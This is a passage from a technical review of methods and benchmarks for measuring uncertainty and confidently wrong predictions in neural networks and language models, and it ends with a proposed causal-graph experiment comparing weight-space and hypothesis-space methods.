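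Researchers who test uncertainty scores on unfamiliar inputs usually report the AUROC, the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs in which the unfamiliar input gets the higher uncertainty score. If the familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the unfamiliar ones 0.3 and 0.7, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network with 99.9% confidence on every familiar image and 99.5% on every unfamiliar one would get a perfect AUROC of 1, even if all its answers about the unfamiliar images were wrong.

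The selective error measures confidently wrong predictions directly:

selective error at t = (wrong answers with stated probability ≥ t) / (all answers with stated probability ≥ t)

If a model gives 2,000 answers with a probability of at least 99%, and 30 are wrong, its selective error at 99% is 1.5%. A model that never reaches 99% makes no such errors, so the number of confident answers matters too. Small tests are unreliable, since a model with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 confident answers. Many benchmarks avoid choosing a threshold. They reject the questions on which the model is most uncertain, measure its accuracy on the rest, and average this accuracy over all rejection rates.

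An average can still hide rare confident errors. Suppose a network answers 10,000 questions, assigns each answer a probability of 99.9%, and gets ten wrong. Its calibration error is zero and its selective error is 0.1%. But if 20 of the questions were of an unfamiliar kind and all ten errors fell among them, the network was wrong on half of those questions despite assigning its answers 99.9% probability. Assigning 50% to those 20 answers instead would have lowered the average log loss only from 0.011 to 0.003 bits. A change that small would be easy to miss on a harder test with an average loss of 0.3 bits.

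### Two coins that look alike

Scores for single predictions also cannot separate ignorance from chance. Each of these coins has a 50% probability of heads on the next toss:

| Coin | Heads on one toss | Ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Unknown bias, with all values from 0 to 1 equally probable | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally probable | 0.5 | 0.5 |

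*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the fair coin and the coin with two identical sides to show why this matters for decisions. Suppose someone has eleven tosses, may choose either coin each time and wants as many heads as possible. Tossing only the fair coin gives 5.5 heads on average. Tossing the other coin first, then keeping it after heads or switching to the fair coin after tails, gives an average of 8. A system with only the single-toss probabilities has no reason to try the other coin.

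They therefore score joint predictions, in which each candidate h predicts several outcomes before the averaging:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ, D) = Σ P(h | D) × P(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, h)

In their test, a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns points in a plane to two classes. Each method learns from between 1 and 1,000 labelled points. The random network supplies the true probabilities, so the researchers could measure how far each method's predictions were from them, using the KL divergence in nats:

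| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss on one point | Loss on ten points together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

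On single points, the methods are almost indistinguishable. A single network treats the labels of ten points as independent, so its loss on all ten is roughly ten times its loss on one. Ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop do no better. Prior functions make a large difference, mostly when there are few data. They are fixed random networks added to the ensemble's members. Training has to cancel their effect near the data, but the members continue to disagree elsewhere. Langevin sampling did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

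Osband and colleagues also had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, leaving out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. After 50,000 rounds, the reward a method had missed was closely correlated with its loss on ten points but not significantly with its loss on one point. The ranking changed little when they varied the activation function or the width of the random network. However, all of these problems came from small simulated networks, and the methods used networks of a similar design.

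In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved that a system with a small log loss on single predictions can make decisions no better than random guesses, but that a small enough joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions. They also introduced the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one. It takes the ordinary network's features and some random numbers z, and adjusts the output. Using the same z for several inputs gives one candidate's joint prediction, and averaging over many draws of z gives the system's joint prediction. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's accuracy or ordinary log loss. The epinet has one setting of its weights and generates no readable hypotheses,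 so it belongs to neither family.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) objects that epinet training yields good joint predictions only on the assumption that the data come from a distribution of a known form. The paper reports evidence that the uncertainty estimates can be wrong when this assumption fails. The proposed alternative is to train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. If p is the unknown probability of "yes", then

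P(both answers are yes) − P(one answer is yes)² = variance of p

This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the coin with two identical sides. The drawback is that most data sets contain only one answer per question.

### Testing the spread of the predictions

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration that works on ordinary data sets. The test groups inputs on which the sampled networks make similar predictions. In each group, the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and the observed frequency should equal the variance of the predictions.

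Suppose two networks predict 0.6 and 0.8 for a group, so the variance of their predictions is 0.01. If 70% of the group's labels are positive, the average squared distance between the predictions and 0.7 is also 0.01, and the networks pass. If only 50% are positive, the average squared distance from 0.5 is (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05, which exceeds the variance by 0.04.

This excess is always the squared difference between the observed frequency and the mean prediction, here (0.5 − 0.7)². The test therefore checks the mean separately for each pattern of disagreement, which makes it stricter than ordinary calibration. But it does not check whether the networks disagree by the right amount. If half of all tosses land heads, a model passes whether all its networks predict 0.5 or half predict 0 and half predict 1. Hoarau also proves that when a model passes, the spread adds no information about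 the outcome beyond the mean prediction.

For the experiments, Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not". Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of units, did well. Deep ensembles and last-layer Laplace had errors of about 0.01, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression, a model with a straight decision boundary, scored 0.00 on nine tasks but failed completely on trucks with 0.24, which is easy to miss in its average of 0.024.

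Tests that rank inputs by uncertainty must first reduce the spread of predictions to a single number, and the way they do this affects the results. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* compares two representations of the same four to ten predictions for each input. One is a distribution that gives every prediction equal weight. The other is a set that records only the lowest and highest probability of each class, so predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for "cat" become the range from 0.2 to 0.7.

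They tried three measures of uncertainty for each representation, on six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian network. The table gives the average AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images were ships from other collections and corrupted images for the ship classifier, and house numbers and clothing for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Measure | Other ships | Corrupted ships | House numbers | Clothing |
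|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution: mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Distribution: variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Distribution: Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Set: generalised Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Set: entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Set: maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

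The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predictions lie from the single prediction closest to them all, and the generalised Hartley measure reflects how many classes the ranges leave possible. On house numbers, replacing mutual information with the Hartley measure raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.830 without changing any network. Many new methods gain less than this, but the Hartley measure considers every subset of the classes, which is impossible with a thousand classes. Neither representation was consistently better. The entropy difference did badly on ships, perhaps because it gives a range from 0.5 to 1 the same score as a range from 0 to 1. When the models could abstain on uncertain inputs, the choice of measure mattered much less, with average accuracies on CIFAR-10 between 97.6% and 98.2%.

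### The probly benchmark

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package and uses it to compare more than 20 methods on the same tasks. The table shows some of the ImageNet results. "Selective accuracy" is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. "Similar" images show objects that resemble the training classes but do not belong to them, and "distant" images show textures or wild species.

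| Method | Selective accuracy | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, distant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
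| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Credal methods represent uncertainty as a set; the credal wrapper, for example, records the range of an ensemble's predictions. No method was best in every comparison, and a single network is hard to beat at declining questions. Posterior networks, which train one network to output its own uncertainty, did worst. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble and the credal wrapper tied for the best selective accuracy (0.997), but the wrapper was better at detecting distant images (0.952 against 0.928). Bayes by Backprop beat the single network at declining questions on ImageNet but did worse on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks all started from existing trained weights, so ensembles trained from scratch might disagree more usefully.

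In active learning on one set of simulated tables, a deep ensemble did worse when it chose examples for people to label by epistemic uncertainty (78.3% average accuracy) than by total uncertainty (85.7%), although epistemic uncertainty ought to be the best guide. A single network reached 87.5% with random choices and 89.0% when it chose examples whose two most probable classes were closest in probability. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did better than the single network, at 84.3% against 81.5%, but mainly because it was a stronger classifier. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty helps by pointing to examples near the boundary between classes. They add that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea itself.

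They also used images that many people had labelled, so that the share of votes for each class approximates its true probability. A good credal set should contain these shares. On microscope pictures of mouse bone, the sets from three credal methods contained them for only 3% to 5% of the images. On magnetic resonance images of varying quality, one method reached 83%, but with very wide sets, while the other two reached 23% and 27%. With about 15 votes per bone image, a vote share can miss the true probability by more than ten percentage points, so these figures overstate the failure, but the sets still look much too narrow.

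### The law of total probability as a test

These benchmarks cover classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Bengio's proposed Predictor would give probabilities to statements in ordinary language, for which the correct posterior is usually unknown. Its probabilities should at least agree with one another. If z stands for the possible states of some unknown fact, such as whether a source is careful, then

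P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

*Latent Coherence* reports how well seven existing language models satisfy this law. None of them had special training for it. Each item contains some records from which a model has to infer the unknown fact, and there are four families:

- *Source* items contain conflicting reports about a claim, along with each source's past record. The unknown fact is whether one source is careful or careless.
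- *Diagnostic* items contain an inspection log, and the unknown fact is which of three faults a machine has.
- *Causal* items contain a table of counts and ask what would happen after an intervention. A third variable affects both the treatment and the outcome.
- *HoVer* items break a complex claim into smaller ones and give reports about each. Invented names prevent the models from answering from memory.

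In one source item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the answer is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model received each of these questions in a separate conversation, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. The residual is the difference in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), between its direct answer and the sum calculated from its other answers. If a model got all the parts right but gave 0.40 as its direct answer, the residual would be 0.41.

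Some residuals arise only because a model's answers vary with the wording. The study therefore worded some items in three different ways and estimated how much of the residual persisted across the wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Variation with wording | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
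| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The persistent part is a root mean square over fewer items, so a few large failures can push it above the mean residual, as with DeepSeek. GPT and Opus were off by less than two percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers. Repeated sampling would average those out, while much of Gemini's residual would remain. The estimates are rough because the persistent part comes from only 83 cases per model, and it could be zero for Opus, Grok and GLM.

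When the source and diagnostic items stated every probability, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.06. The largest residuals came from HoVer items with verbal descriptions such as "almost always correct", where Haiku reached 0.80 and Gemini 0.64. Longer reasoning did not help, even in comparisons between wordings of the same question. The models had almost no trouble with the causal items, apart from two answers. In one, DeepSeek gave 0.6735, the observed success rate among slowly charged batteries. The correct answer for batteries made to charge slowly was 0.605, and DeepSeek had answered every part of that calculation correctly.

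Answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 to 0.62 within each model, and answers with a residual above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a residual below 0.1. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since two answers that differ widely cannot both be close to the truth. The residual is still a useful warning because calculating it doesn't require the correct answer.

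It does not show which answer to trust. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the sum was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Over all items, the sum was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases. Splitting questions into cases, as Bengio's Explainer would do, would therefore not by itself have made most of these models more accurate.

A Bayesian predictor must be coherent, because exact posterior probabilities always obey the law, but a coherent predictor can still be wrong. A model that always gave 0.5 for both P(X) and P(X | z) would have a residual of zero, provided its values of P(z) added up to one. A network that had settled on theory B in the earlier example and consistently gave harm a probability of 0.01 would also have a residual of zero, even if theory A were true.

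### Penalties for confident errors

Most tests of factual knowledge count only correct answers, so a guess can never lower the score. *I-CALM* (2026) cites the argument that such grading discourages models from admitting ignorance. The grading also treats all errors alike, however confident the model was. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports that a model answering questions from retrieved documents had a calibration error of 0.318 and gave many of its wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8.

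A simple remedy is to give one point for a correct answer, none for declining and −k for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (k + 1)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of k = 4, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 80%. A 99% threshold requires k = 99. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) analyses the same rule as a training reward, where the size of the penalty sets the threshold a model learns.

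The best-known test of this kind is AA-Omniscience. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the leading models scored only slightly above zero because they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of false answers among models that get at least 45% right. Voss (2026) reports that rate as 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. A low rate means little by itself, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer almost every question. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a model with only a billion weights had the lowest rate, at 1%. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.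 High-risk decisions require far more confidence than that.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam is designed to find rare errors by repeating easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model answered 92.4% of the questions correctly every time. Repetition makes small error rates visible, since a model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row. It also exposes intermittent errors, but a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would look perfectly consistent.

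## Tests in which several explanations fit the data

A test can show that a network chose arbitrarily between explanations only if the explanations give different answers to some of the test's questions. For example, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days an infected person stays infectious. Early case counts show this growth rate but not β or D individually. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the counts as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 5% with the second.

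*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this epidemic model to introduce underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined the forecast.

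When training is underspecified, retrained copies of a network fail in different ways. This differs from the case in which the training data contain a misleading clue that every accurate model should use. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so ink predicts cancer in clinical photographs. Networks trained on such photographs would all tend to fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

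### Equally accurate networks that fail differently

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pre-trained weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across networks. The distortions are at full strength. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

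| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The networks differed ten or twenty times as much on some distortions as on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would perform best on distorted ones.

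Retraining exposes only part of the problem, however, because retrained networks can make the same mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 networks chose different classes for 51% of the ObjectNet images, so they agreed on 49%. Both could be right on at most 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Two BiT networks, which were more accurate, disagreed on only 25% of the images, but by the same calculation they also gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

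Networks trained for other tasks differed in similar ways. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on pictures from the four cameras used in training but clearly different calibration on pictures from the new one. The evidence from skin photographs was weaker, because the networks varied more than chance would readily explain on only one skin type.

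D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out what a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Even linear models were underspecified. Among 1,000 genetic risk scores that did about equally well on British patients, accuracy on these patients hardly predicted accuracy on other patients (rank correlation 0.14).

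### When shape and background coincide

The rules that fit are easiest to identify when the experimenter plants them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used photographs of water birds and land birds, and kept only training images in which water birds appear against water and land birds against land. A network can then fit every label by looking at either the bird or the background. Their method, DivDis, has three steps:

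1. Two output layers on top of a shared network both learn to predict the training labels.
2. On unlabelled images from the new setting, where some birds appear against the other background, a penalty pushes the two sets of predictions towards statistical independence.
3. A person labels a few of the images on which the two output layers disagree most, and the more accurate output layer is kept.

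The penalty encourages independence rather than simple disagreement because the two output layers could give opposite answers on every new image while both used only the background.

The table shows accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst:

| Method, with two networks or output layers | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
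| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better of the ordinary ensemble's two networks gained about one percentage point, so probably neither had learned to rely on the bird. The ensemble was therefore missing a mode, which reweighting the two networks could not have added.

In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended task was to recognise the vehicle. When Lee and colleagues mixed the pairs, conventional methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy.

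DivDis had an important advantage, because it could use unlabelled images in which the two cues predicted different labels. It did worse than an earlier method on portraits in which the misleading cue was only partly correlated with the label. When both methods had group labels during tuning, the earlier method reached 81.1% accuracy in the worst group and DivDis reached 55.0%. All these results measure accuracy, so they don't show how often a method was wrong with 99% confidence.

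### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, examined the confidence of such networks by sorting the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and giving each class its own colour, either across the whole image or in a single pixel. They then tested ensembles of three networks on uncoloured images of the digit 0. With a strong colour cue across the image, the members often gave confident but contradictory answers. If each member is certain of a different class, the averaged probability is one third for each, which is a clear warning. With the single-pixel cue in every training image, the members began to agree again as training went on, and the warning weakened.

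An ensemble's disagreement depends heavily on which solution each training run reaches. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that changing the random seed contributed far more to the uncertainty than resampling the training data, even with only 5% of the training images. An ensemble can therefore split evenly between two explanations when one fits the data better, or miss an explanation that fits as well as those it finds.

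Samplers of explicit hypotheses can miss explanations too. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to propose causal graphs, three-dimensional shapes and genetic rules that fit some observations. In the causal task, changing a variable affects everything downstream of it. If changing A affects B and C, and changing B affects C, then the chain A → B → C fits with or without an arrow from A to C. The researchers listed every valid answer, so they could measure what share a model found.

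The models often proposed valid hypotheses, but they found a smaller share of all the valid ones as the number of possibilities grew. Suppose 100 graphs are valid, and a model puts 95% of its probability on five of them and spreads the rest evenly over the other 95. In 100 independent samples, it would find about ten of the graphs on average, whereas a model that gave all 100 equal probability would find about 63. Every sample would be valid in both cases. The models in the study included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced.

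Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, come close to comparing explicit alternatives with an ensemble, but for ambiguous questions instead of ambiguous training data. The answer to "Who won the race?", for example, depends on which race the user meant. They generated several clarified versions of each question and measured how much the answer varied between them. In one test with a small Gemma model, this variation separated incomplete questions from complete ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for disagreement within an ensemble. The ordinary entropy of the answers, measured without any clarifications, reached 0.73, so much of the advantage over the ensemble on that test did not require clarifications. On a second set of questions, the AUROC was 0.66 for variation between clarified versions, 0.54 for ensemble disagreement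 and 0.50 for ordinary entropy.

Dhir and colleagues ran the closest test on causal questions, using MACE-TNP, a network that averages over causal graphs. With 40 variables, it scored 666, compared with 683 for the next-best method (lower is better). But the main comparisons were with methods that infer graphs, and did not include a deep ensemble or an ordinary predictor with a sampled weight posterior.

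A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that compares weight posteriors, deep ensembles and samplers of explicit hypotheses on the same data and questions. Such a study may exist, but the available results do not establish which family makes fewer confidently wrong predictions.

### A proposed comparison

The following design is a new proposal, not a published experiment. It uses simulated worlds that are simple enough for exact answers:

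1. A computer draws a causal graph on five yes-or-no variables, in which each variable has at most one parent. There are 1,296 such graphs, all equally probable.
2. A variable without a parent is a fair coin flip. Any other variable copies or reverses its parent, with an exception once in 10,000 times.
3. The computer generates 2,000 observations and gives them to every method.
4. It asks one question about the world and compares each method's answer with a simulated outcome.

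The same design works with 20 variables, although there are then about 10^25 graphs, too many to list. A determinant formula for counting trees gives the sum over all of them, so the exact posterior can still be computed.

Each world has one of three kinds of question. The exact answer in the table is the posterior predictive probability of the outcome that the training data seem to suggest.

| Question | Exact answer | Answer from a single explanation |
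|---|---|---|
| Familiar input: X is "yes", as in many training rows, so is Y? | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| Conflicting cues: two variables that always agreed in training now disagree, so which does Y follow? | 50% for each | Nearly 100% for one of them |
| Intervention: X and Y are linked only to each other, and someone sets X, so does Y match? | 75% | Nearly 100% or 50% |

The 75% is the average of nearly 100% if X causes Y and 50% if Y causes X. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are in the same Markov equivalence class.

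The test compares four methods with the exact posterior on the same questions. The first is Hamiltonian or Langevin sampling of the weight posterior, with chains that start from several trained networks, as Sommer and Rügamer recommend. The other three are a deep ensemble, a GFlowNet that samples graphs, and a prior-data fitted network trained on simulated interventions.

A comparison at equal computation has to include the fitted network's training. If training takes 500 processor hours and the network then answers questions about 30,000 worlds, that is one minute of training per world. The other methods should also get one minute per world, plus the short time the fitted network needs for each answer. The network's simulated data sets count as part of its prior, not as extra observations of the world being tested. Every method also gets the same budget for tuning, on separate worlds.

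The experiment has three conditions:

- *Usual priors.* The weight posterior and the ensemble use ordinary networks that predict one variable from the others. The graph sampler and the fitted network use the causal prior that generated the worlds.
- *Shared causal prior.* Each network in the weight-space methods becomes a complete causal model, like the earlier two-variable model with the extra weight s. Here, extra weights select each variable's parent, with a prior that makes all the permitted graphs equally probable.
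- *Truth excluded.* All four methods use causal models whose prior rules out the possibility that Y causes X, but Y does cause X in every world.

The last condition tests the limits of inference by giving the true theory a prior probability of zero. The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues require that probability to be above zero, so they don't apply here. Even the exact posterior will assign nearly all its probability to Y matching X after an intervention, and that prediction will be wrong half the time.

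One variant keeps both causal directions in the prior but gives X and Y a hidden common cause in every world. The prior again excludes the truth, but the exact answer stays at 75% because the remaining explanations disagree. Excluding the truth therefore causes confident errors only when the remaining explanations are wrong in the same way.

### Predictions and what each result would mean

The main measure is the error rate among answers with more than 99% confidence, reported with the share of questions that receive such an answer. If inference works well on the intervention questions, each of the ensemble's five members should settle on one permitted graph at random when it has the causal prior.

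| Condition | Weight posterior | Ensemble of five | Graph sampler and fitted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual priors | 100% answered, 25% wrong | 100% answered, 25% wrong | 0% answered |
| Shared causal prior | 0% answered | 3% answered, 25% wrong | 0% answered |
| Truth excluded | 100% answered, 50% wrong | 100% answered, 50% wrong | 100% answered, 50% wrong |

Under the usual priors, an ordinary network always predicts that Y will match X. This is right in nearly every world where X causes Y and in half of the worlds where Y causes X, so 25% of its answers are wrong. With the shared prior, the ensemble is confident only if all five members learn X → Y, which happens in one world out of 32. The weight posterior may do worse than predicted because its chains can get stuck on one graph. If all the chains stayed with the same randomly chosen direction, half of the questions would get a confident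 answer, and a quarter of those answers would be wrong.

If the hypothesis-space methods do better under the usual priors but not under the shared prior, their advantage comes from the prior alone. If they still make fewer confident errors under the shared prior, while answering about as many familiar questions, the result favours the hypothesis-space family. The result would instead favour the weight-space family if the weight posterior or the ensemble made fewer such errors under the same conditions. This could happen with 20 variables, for example, if the graph sampler missed plausible graphs that separate chains or networks found.

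If the fitted network did well and the graph sampler did not, the success would be due to training on simulated data sets, not to generating explicit hypotheses. If a method made fewer errors than the exact posterior in the truth-excluded condition, it would have done so by not following its prior. This would be useful only if the method still gave confident answers to familiar questions.

With five variables, most of the difference will probably come from the prior, since a graph sampler and a well-designed weight sampler should both handle 1,296 graphs. The version with 20 variables is a harder test of inference.

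### How many answers the test needs

If a method's confident answers were wrong 0.1% of the time, the probability of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent answers would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

If a method makes no errors in 3,000 answers, its error rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If it makes one error, the same bound requires about 4,700 answers. Even the exact posterior will sometimes make an error because of random exceptions, about 0.3 errors per 3,000 familiar questions on average, so its results should appear beside those of the other methods.

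Only confident answers count toward the 3,000. When cues conflict, an ensemble of five would be unanimous only about 6% of the time, so collecting 3,000 confident answers would take about 48,000 worlds. A high error rate takes far fewer answers to detect. If 25% of confident answers are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one error.

The answers are independent only if each comes from a different world. A method that chose the wrong graph might get all ten questions about it wrong, so 3,000 answers from 300 worlds could carry as little information as 300 independent ones. A test with no errors would then establish only that the error rate is below about 1%. The fitted network must also be trained several times, because its answers to 3,000 worlds measure only one set of weights. D'Amour and colleagues showed that a network trained from another seed could behave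 differently on unusual questions.

When the exact posterior is known, researchers can detect some failures without waiting for a method to give a wrong answer. For example, a method that assigns 99.9% probability to its answer to an intervention question is overconfident if the exact probability is 75%, even if the answer turns out to be right.

### From small worlds to large models

Success on these tests may not carry over to large models, because a network that solves a problem in one form can fail when the same problem is presented differently. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extends the tests of Agarwal and colleagues from uncertainty about one rule to uncertainty about the kind of rule. In one task, each sequence pairs 16 inputs with 16 outputs, either by adding a fixed number (and starting again from 0 after 15) or in an arbitrary order.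 If the two kinds of rule are equally likely at the start, two pairs that fit the same addition rule raise the probability of addition to 94%, and a third raises it to 99.5%.

| Task | Smaller transformer | Larger transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers with fixed meanings | 0.12 bits (2.8 million weights) | 0.005 bits (152 million weights) |
| Addition, symbols with new meanings in each sequence | 1.28 bits (2.8 million weights) | 1.17 bits (316 million weights) |
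| Multiplication followed by addition, fixed meanings | 1.11 bits (2.8 million weights) | 1.12 bits (25 million weights) |

More weights helped only when the network had already learned to recognise the kind of rule. In the task with changing symbols, the networks treated every rule as an arbitrary pairing, which made their predictions too uncertain rather than confidently wrong. On a related task, five general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had average errors of 0.55 to 1.07 bits in the entropy of their predictions, compared with about 0.01 for a small transformer trained on the task. The five models are now old and had no special training for the task, and the researchers could measure their probabilities only roughly.

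Size also affects how much networks disagree. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of models trained from different seeds diverge during training and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest did not reconverge. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. An ensemble of small networks may therefore signal uncertainty where an ensemble of large ones would not, whether the large networks agree on the right answer or on the same mistake.

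Small worlds differ from questions in ordinary language mainly in having a complete list of explanations. The experimenter can check whether a graph sampler has missed one, and can train a fitted network on the true prior. Nobody has such a list for questions in ordinary language, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may repeat a few hypotheses when asked for many.

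An intermediate test doesn't need a complete list of explanations. Sommer and Rügamer recommend evaluating Bayesian methods on modern networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights. An experimenter could plant two cues that always coincide in the training images or texts of such networks, and choose at random which cue determines the label when they conflict. On average, no method could be right more than half the time on the conflicting cases, so 99% confidence in any answer would be unjustified, even though nobody could compute the full posterior.
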